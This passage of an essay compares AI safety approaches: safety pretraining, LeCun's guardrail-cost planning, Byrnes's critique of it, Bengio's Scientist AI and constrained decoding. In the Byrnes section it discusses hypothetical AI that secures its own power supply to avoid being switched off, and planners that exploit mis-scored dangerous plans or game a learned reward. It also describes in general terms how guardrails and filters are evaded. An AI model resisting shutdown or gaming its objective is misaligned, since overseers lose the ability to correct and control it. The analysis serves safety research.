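The objection that the models are small is harder to answer. The largest in these pretraining experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and none could do the kind of work that makes frontier models dangerous. The benefits might grow or shrink with model size. Ji and colleagues found that larger models revert more strongly towards their pretraining behaviour, which would make safe pretraining more valuable. *Beyond Safe Data* tested models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters and found that safety pretraining helped at every size. But models given verdicts only in post-training became much better at recognising unsafe text as they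 grew, which narrowed the gap. A larger model may also be better at working out facts that a developer has removed from its training data.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content by August 2025, but none had said precisely what it removed or how it measured the effect. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a released model's safety comes from this filtering.

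Most of these methods also keep next-token prediction and change only the text, so they don't address the objection that the objective itself is the problem. Korbak and colleagues tried changing the objective, for instance by directly penalising the model for predicting bad text, but conditional training generally did better. A more recent exception, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), uses reinforcement learning, a technique from post-training, to reward the model for safe continuations during continued pretraining.

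Few of the researchers want to replace post-training. *Alignment Pretraining* presents its method as a complement to it, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. The verdict experiment shows that pretraining can be useless until post-training builds on it. Maini and colleagues make the strongest claim for starting early, that "alignment is not unlearning", but their final models also went through safety post-training.

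## Putting safety into the objective a system optimises when it acts

A language model picks each token by how likely it is, not by what will happen as a result, however carefully its developer chooses the training text. LeCun proposes replacing this step with a system that would predict the results of possible actions and carry out the ones that best meet an objective that includes safety. He calls this objective-driven AI and described it in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*.

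### From perception to action

Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch a box from a shelf 10 metres down an aisle, and people are working beyond the 8-metre mark. A perception module turns the camera images into a list of numbers that represents the state of the warehouse, and a memory fills in what the robot can't currently see. A world model takes that state and a possible action, such as driving forward for a second, and predicts the next state. The system can feed each predicted state back into the model with the next action to work out where a sequence of actions would lead before the robot moves.

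The system then scores each sequence. The task cost is zero if the robot ends up at the shelf and rises with its distance from it. The guardrail cost rises whenever a predicted state is dangerous, for instance because the robot is among the workers. LeCun applies the guardrail to every state along the path, since a robot can hit someone on its way to a safe parking place. The system looks for the actions a₀, …, aₖ₋₁ that minimise

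C(sₖ) + λ · [G(s₁) + … + G(sₖ)], with sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

where s₀ is the state that the robot perceives, f is the world model, C is the task cost, G is the guardrail cost and λ is the weight given to safety.

Engineers have planned this way since the 1960s and call the method model predictive control. They usually write the world model as equations, but LeCun wants the system to learn it, because nobody can reduce a chemical plant, a patient or a robot handling ordinary objects to a few equations.

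LeCun's preferred method of learning is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that tried to predict every pixel of a video would have to guess details it has no information about, such as the faces in a part of the room that the camera hasn't reached. JEPA instead encodes the present and future scenes as representations and learns to predict the future one from the present one, so it can leave out unpredictable details. This could make a system less safe, because a guardrail can only penalise what the representation contains, and a child running into the aisle is both hard to predict and important to avoid. LeCun also trains the encoder to keep as much information as it can, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

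Longer tasks need plans at several levels. LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris, which nobody could plan as a series of muscle movements. A high-level plan (get to the airport, catch a plane) sets goals for a lower-level one (go down to the street, find a taxi). His design applies guardrails at every level. In *World Models*, a June talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun (2026) called this kind of planning an unsolved problem and recommended it as a topic for doctoral students.

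### Energy functions and search by gradient

The total cost in this design is an example of an energy function. An energy-based model takes two inputs, x and y, and gives a number F(x, y), which is low when the two fit together and high when they don't. For instance, x could be a question and y an answer, or x the state of the warehouse and y a plan. The model only scores y, so the system has to search for a y with low energy, and it can search longer when the problem is harder.

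Energies can be turned into probabilities with

P(y | x) = e^(−c · F(x, y)) / Z(x)

where c is a positive constant and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The solution to the RLHF objective has the same exponential form, with the reward in place of the negative energy. LeCun prefers to use energies directly, because calculating Z(x) means adding up over every possible y, which is hopeless for something like video.

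If y is a list of continuous numbers and F is smooth, the system can search by following the gradient. Suppose the robot chooses only the distance a it drives, and the task cost is (10 − a)². At a = 0 the slope is −20, so driving further lowers the cost. If the system increases a by a tenth of the slope's size each time, it tries 0, 2, 3.6, 4.88 and so on, closing a fifth of the remaining distance to 10 at each step. Each trial has a lower cost than the last, which is why LeCun thinks it wasteful to sample many complete answers and keep the best.

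Gradient search doesn't work directly on text because it relies on small adjustments, and a word can't be changed gradually into another word. In the 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun proposed searching over an abstract representation of the answer and letting a simple language model put the result into words. A guardrail on that representation would protect the reader only to the extent that the final text matched it.

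An energy function trained only on pairs that fit together can learn to give everything low energy, which LeCun calls collapse. One remedy is to add bad pairs and push their energy up, but there are far too many kinds of bad pair to cover. LeCun prefers to limit how much of the space can have low energy, so that lowering it around the training examples raises it elsewhere. This suits a guardrail in principle, because unfamiliar states would count as dangerous by default. It would also make the robot less likely to do anything new, much as a cautious filter blocks harmless questions.

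### Penalties and hard constraints

Nothing can alter LeCun's guardrail function once the designer has fixed it, but the system may still take actions that the function penalises. If the guardrail is one term in a sum, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the penalty.

Suppose a plan gains 10 on the task and has a guardrail cost of 3. If λ is 2, the penalty is 6 and the plan still scores 4 more than doing nothing, so the system carries it out. A hard constraint that accepts only plans with a guardrail cost of zero would reject it, whatever the gain. Raising λ above 3.33 would also reject this plan, but a plan with the same guardrail cost and a gain of 100 would need a λ above 33.3. To choose a fixed weight that is always high enough, the designer would have to know the largest gain the system could find.

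The robot in the aisle has the same problem. Suppose the system plans a single move, and the guardrail cost is (a − 8)² once the robot passes the 8-metre mark. Setting the slope of the total cost to zero gives a stopping point of a = (10 + 8λ) / (1 + λ) metres.

| Weight on the guardrail (λ) | Where the robot stops |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 m |
| 2 | 8.67 m |
| 10 | 8.18 m |
| 100 | 8.02 m |
| Hard constraint | 8 m |

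The penalty never fully keeps the robot out, because the penalty barely rises just past the mark, while the robot still gains by moving closer to the shelf. A designer can fix this example by starting the penalty earlier or making it steeper.

A system with hard constraints needs a fallback for when every available plan breaks one, as when a car can't avoid hitting something. Uncertainty is a more common problem. LeCun's world model can predict several possible outcomes for a plan, and he says the system could plan for the average or for the worst. Suppose a plan gains 10 but has a 1% chance of an accident with a guardrail cost of 100. Its average guardrail cost is 1, so with λ at 2 the penalty is 2 and the system accepts the plan. If the system plans for the worst case, the penalty is 200 and it rejects the plan. But planning for the worst would also rule out driving at all, since any trip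 could end in an accident, so in practice a designer has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Safe RLHF requires a similar choice when setting its limit on average cost, but it applies that limit during training.

LeCun's public descriptions fit a penalty better than a constraint. At ETH Zurich he said that such a system has to "obey and optimize" the guardrail, and that it minimises the guardrail and task objectives together. The claim that the system is safe by design depends on whether he means that it must obey the guardrail or that it can trade the guardrail off against its task.

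### Does every extra token make failure more likely?

LeCun's best-known argument against the alternative is that language models can't be made safe or accurate at all. In the slides of his 2024 Harvard lecture, he supposes that each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, a 100-token answer is correct 90% of the time, a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. He concluded that these models are "doomed" and that nobody can fix the problem without a major redesign.

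The arithmetic is right, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that errors at different tokens are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" in the interview. At this error rate, a 1,000-token answer contains one wrong token on average. If the same number of errors came in bursts of ten, about 90% of such answers would contain no errors.

The other assumption is that an answer never recovers from an error. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error at each token and, after an error, a 5% chance at each further token of correcting it. The share of tokens at which the answer has no uncorrected error then settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.001), or 98%, however long the text gets. A model can recover in this way when it writes out its reasoning, runs its own code or checks a proof.

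Language models now complete long proofs that a computer can check, and software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The formula requires an error rate below one in 1.4 million for a 50% chance of success on a task of a million tokens. Either models have become that reliable or they correct their mistakes, and in both cases long outputs are not bound to fail. The formula applies to any long text, so a proof is a fair test of it even if mathematics is a poor test of intelligence, as LeCun could argue. At ETH Zurich he listed proving theorems among the things that are hard for people but not that difficult for computers.

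The argument also describes safety failures poorly. In the aligned Llama 2 that Qi and colleagues studied, the first few tokens largely determined whether a response was harmful, so the model did not drift slowly into harmful text and its errors were far from independent. Training the model to recover from harmful openings then stopped most attacks that supplied one, which should have been impossible if the problem required a redesign.

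Planners face compounding errors too. If a world model has a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each step, a prediction 25 steps ahead has about a 78% chance of containing no serious mistake. Engineers deal with this by having the system carry out the first part of a plan, look at the result and plan again. A language model does much the same when it reads the output of its own code.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun gives three limitations of language models: they try to predict unpredictable details, they lack a world model to plan with, and fine-tuning can't cover the long tail of questions. He does not list compounding error. He also accepts that systems that generate many answers and select the best do search, in a "very primitive" way. This position is more defensible than the compounding-error formula.

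### Who writes the guardrail?

The most detailed criticism of the design comes from Steve Byrnes, who works full time on aligning this kind of brain-like AI. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that controlling such a system depends entirely on a cost function nobody knows how to write, though he doesn't dispute that control is possible.

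In the 2022 paper, LeCun calls the fixed part of the objective the intrinsic cost, which plays the role of innate drives in an animal. He suggested it might include pain, hunger (a low battery) and curiosity, as well as social drives such as enjoying human company and praise and finding human pain unpleasant. Byrnes argues that the selfish drives make a system harder to control. A robot that minimises hunger, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. Removing hunger from the list doesn't solve this, because a system will do better at almost any goal if nobody can switch it off.

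The social drives are meant to counteract this, but the paper describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how to build them. People could watch video from the robot and score each frame from 1 to 10 on whether humans are nearby, happy, in pain or praising the robot. A neural network could learn to predict the scores, and the designer could then freeze the network inside the cost module. But a robot that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin, so that they thanked it deliriously, would get nearly perfect scores.

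A designer could add that case to the training data, just as developers add new jailbreaks to theirs. Byrnes thinks patching won't be enough, because the cost function has to score situations unlike any in its training data, and the critic, a learned part that estimates future costs, has to evaluate plans unlike any the system has tried. The planner makes both problems worse by searching for low scores, which can lead it to a terrible plan that has been scored low by mistake.

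This effect can be strong. Suppose the planner considers a million plans, half of them dangerous, and the guardrail misses only one dangerous plan in 10,000. Fifty dangerous plans then get through. If they are no better at the task than the safe ones, the planner picks one of them about once in 10,000 searches. But dangerous plans are often shortcuts. Suppose they score three standard deviations higher on average. The best of the fifty then scores about 5.2 standard deviations above the safe average, compared with about 4.7 for the best of the 500,000 safe plans, so the planner usually picks a dangerous one. A hard constraint doesn't exclude these plans, because the guardrail has scored them as safe.

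LeCun told Fridman that the reward models used in RLHF are very similar to the objectives he wants for planning, and that using them for planning would be much more efficient. In experiments with language models, Gao and colleagues found that as they selected answers more strongly for a high learned reward, true quality rose and then fell. A more efficient search against the same kind of objective would reach that decline sooner.

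One commenter pointed out that LeCun's cost module would take the world model's representation as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might help the cost function generalise but would make labelling harder, because people can't interpret the states they would have to label. He also asked how a frozen cost function could keep working when that representation changes as the system learns. This question has become more practical because Ying Wang, LeCun and two colleagues have developed a world model that responds to mismatches with reality while it is planning, according to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026). If those responses alter the representation, someone would have to check that the cost function still measures the same thing.

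### LeCun's answers

In ZDNET's *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, LeCun addressed the missing details by comparing the 2022 paper to a proposal to build rockets that gives the basic principles but not the engineering. Byrnes expected this answer and rejects it for the cost function. He compares the project to designing a new intelligent species, and says that whether the species will care about people is not a detail to settle later. If that problem is unsolvable or takes too long to solve, researchers could learn how to build powerful AI without knowing how to make it friendly. This is a strong argument about the order of research if the design works as well as LeCun hopes, though it is less urgent while the systems are still pushing blocks around in a simulator.

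LeCun told Fridman that planning can go wrong if the objective doesn't reflect what the designer wants or the world model is inaccurate, and that reinforcement learning could adjust both. But a system can't adjust an immutable guardrail. This protects the guardrail from drift and tampering, but also preserves any mistake in it until a person notices.

LeCun also thinks future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. A cautious planner could use this to avoid plans whose results it can't foresee, which would answer part of Byrnes's objection. In the conversation with Manyika, however, LeCun proposes that when the result of an action is uncertain, the system should take the action, observe what happens and correct its model, as a baby does by throwing toys on the floor. This curiosity improves the world model over time, but it also means the system sometimes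 does dangerous things. LeCun has said that play lets a learner explore what would be too risky to do for real, so presumably much of this would happen in safe surroundings. Byrnes considers penalising unfamiliar plans a promising idea but doesn't know how to do it without severely limiting the system's ability to learn and invent.

LeCun made his strongest claim at ETH Zurich, where he said "you can't jailbreak a system like this" of one with guardrail objectives, whereas someone can always break a language model's fine-tuning. The claim has some merit. A language model receives the user's words and the developer's instructions in one stream, and its training to refuse is spread through the same weights that make it comply. In LeCun's design, the guardrail is a separate function, and no message can make the planner skip it.

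After the talk, an audience member asked how an engineer could express a rule such as "don't bump into the wall" when the system works with learned representations instead of positions in space. LeCun answered that each constraint would need its own small learned component, "basically just a projection", trained on a few examples.

A projection that scores a network's internal representation is very close to the linear probe in Anthropic's filters. Anthropic trains its probe on a lot of synthetic data, backs it up with a larger classifier and still expects people to get past it. A guardrail trained on a few examples would probably work for avoiding a wall, which looks much the same every day. It seems far less likely to work for a rule like "don't help anyone make a weapon". An attacker could get past such a guardrail, even if the planner always applied it, by finding a request whose predicted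 results it scored as harmless.

The guardrail would still have one advantage over a text filter, because it evaluates predicted consequences. For example, if an assistant with access to a company's files received a harmless-looking instruction that would delete the only backup, a text filter would have no grounds to block it, but a good world model would predict the loss.

### What LeCun and AMI Labs have demonstrated

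Most of what LeCun has said in public since 2025 concerns what language models can do, not whether they are safe. In December 2025, on *EP20* of The Information Bottleneck, he dismissed reaching superintelligence through more synthetic data, new reinforcement learning tricks and thousands of people schooling the model in post-training. He thought the hardest part was getting to the intelligence of a dog. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he explained to the RAISE conference in July 2026 why he considers language models a dead end. In a 2026 interview summarised in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, however, he calls them intrinsically unsafe and predicts that the industry will recognise the paradigm shift by early 2027.

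His own alternative is at an early stage. At ETH Zurich he described world models that plan simple pushing tasks and control a double pendulum in simulation, reaching a goal in fewer than 25 steps. One version is small enough to train on a single graphics processor, and he said it needs scaling up. The most striking result comes from V-JEPA, a model that learned from video by predicting missing parts. When a video shows a ball vanishing in mid-air, the model's prediction error rises sharply, which suggests that it has learned something about what is physically possible. V-JEPA was developed at Meta, not at his new company.

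These results support the claim that a system can learn a world model and plan with it, but none of the experiments tested a guardrail. The planners tried to reach a target, and nobody gave them a dangerous shortcut or tried to attack their cost functions. The claim that such a system can't be jailbroken is deduced from a diagram, whereas the fine-tuned models he criticises have been through millions of recorded attacks.

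AMI Labs has published little about its plans. In September 2026 its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* describes AMI Labs' partnership with Nabla, a healthcare company, to simulate the complexity of running a clinic or hospital. The same article quotes LeCun describing his models as controllable because, by construction, "the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". This property is a problem for people who worry about badly chosen goals, because the models would pursue those too.

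The approach looks most promising in the fields AMI Labs has chosen. In a factory, an engineer can define what counts as dangerous (a temperature, a pressure, a distance from a person), measure it and test the guardrail against it. Most harms that chatbot developers worry about depend on what someone later does with information, which is much harder to predict or score.

### Bengio's predictor without goals

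Yoshua Bengio shares LeCun's view that fine-tuning is a poor foundation for safety, but he distrusts systems that pursue goals. He proposes Scientist AI, a system that only makes predictions, and leads research on it at the non-profit LawZero. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that building honesty into an AI system would also make it safe, and that developers could do this by changing how the system is trained, including its training objective.

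A base language model is also trained only to predict, and it will still write lies if the context calls for a liar. Bengio therefore wants a system that predicts what is true instead of what someone would write. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues proposed one that produces theories to explain its data and answers questions by weighing all the plausible ones. The probability that an action does harm is then

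P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | action, theory)

summed over the theories. Suppose a theory with a probability of 95% puts the risk of an action at 0.1%, and another with a probability of 5% puts it at 40%. The overall risk is 2.1%, mostly because of the theory that is probably wrong. A system that relied on its best theory would report 0.1%. Taking unlikely theories seriously is a good defence against a planner that exploits mistakes in a single world model, provided that the correct theory is among those considered.

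Companies want agents that can act, but a predictor only makes predictions. In an interview with Wiblin, Bengio proposes first using the predictor as a guardrail around existing agents that nobody fully trusts. Before the agent acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause various harms, and the system blocks the action if the risk is too high. The next step in his research programme is to build an agent on the same principles as the predictor.

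As a guardrail, the predictor would resemble the filters that companies already use, except that it should have no reason to deceive. It would also share their weakness against repeated attempts, since an agent that can propose many harmful actions needs only one to get through. People would still have to specify which harms to ask about, although asking in plain words is easier than training a separate component for each harm.

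The 2025 paper proposed Scientist AI but did not build it, so the case for it is largely theoretical. The case still needs evidence that a predictor trained on the new objective is more honest than a language model of similar ability, especially on questions where people can't check the answer.

### Hard rules for existing language models

Developers can already impose a hard constraint on current language models through constrained decoding. Before each token, a program checks which tokens could still lead to a text that satisfies a formal rule and sets the probability of all others to zero. The model then samples from the tokens that remain. Any text that breaks the rule therefore has a probability of exactly zero, whereas fine-tuning leaves it with some probability, as the reweighting formula shows.

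Constrained decoding is routinely used to enforce output formats. When OpenAI added it to its commercial service in August 2024, a model with training alone followed complicated formats 93% of the time on the company's own test, and adding constrained decoding raised this to 100%. Prompting cannot change that result, because the rule is applied during decoding rather than learned by the model.

Constrained decoding guarantees only the form of an answer, and it can distort the content. Suppose a model starts an answer with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, and that only 1% of the continuations of A satisfy the rule, while all continuations of B do. About 8% of the model's natural answers that satisfy the rule then start with A. But a token-by-token check lets the model start with A 90% of the time, because a valid ending still exists, and then forces it into one of the rare endings.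 The result obeys the rule but may be something the model would hardly ever have written. A format that leaves no valid way to refuse is particularly hazardous, since it can force the model to answer a request it would have declined.

The bigger limitation for safety is that no grammar separates harmful text from harmless text. A program can ban a list of words, but the model can give the same harmful instructions in other words. If the developer uses a learned classifier as the rule, the guarantee is only as good as the classifier. LeCun's guardrail has the same problem.

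Hard rules are more useful when a language model acts through software tools, because a tool call has a precise form. A developer can make it impossible for an assistant to write a payment order above $100 or a command that deletes files, whatever instructions it receives from a user or a malicious email. Such a rule checks each action, not its consequences, so it would allow a hundred payments of $99 unless the developer also limited the total.
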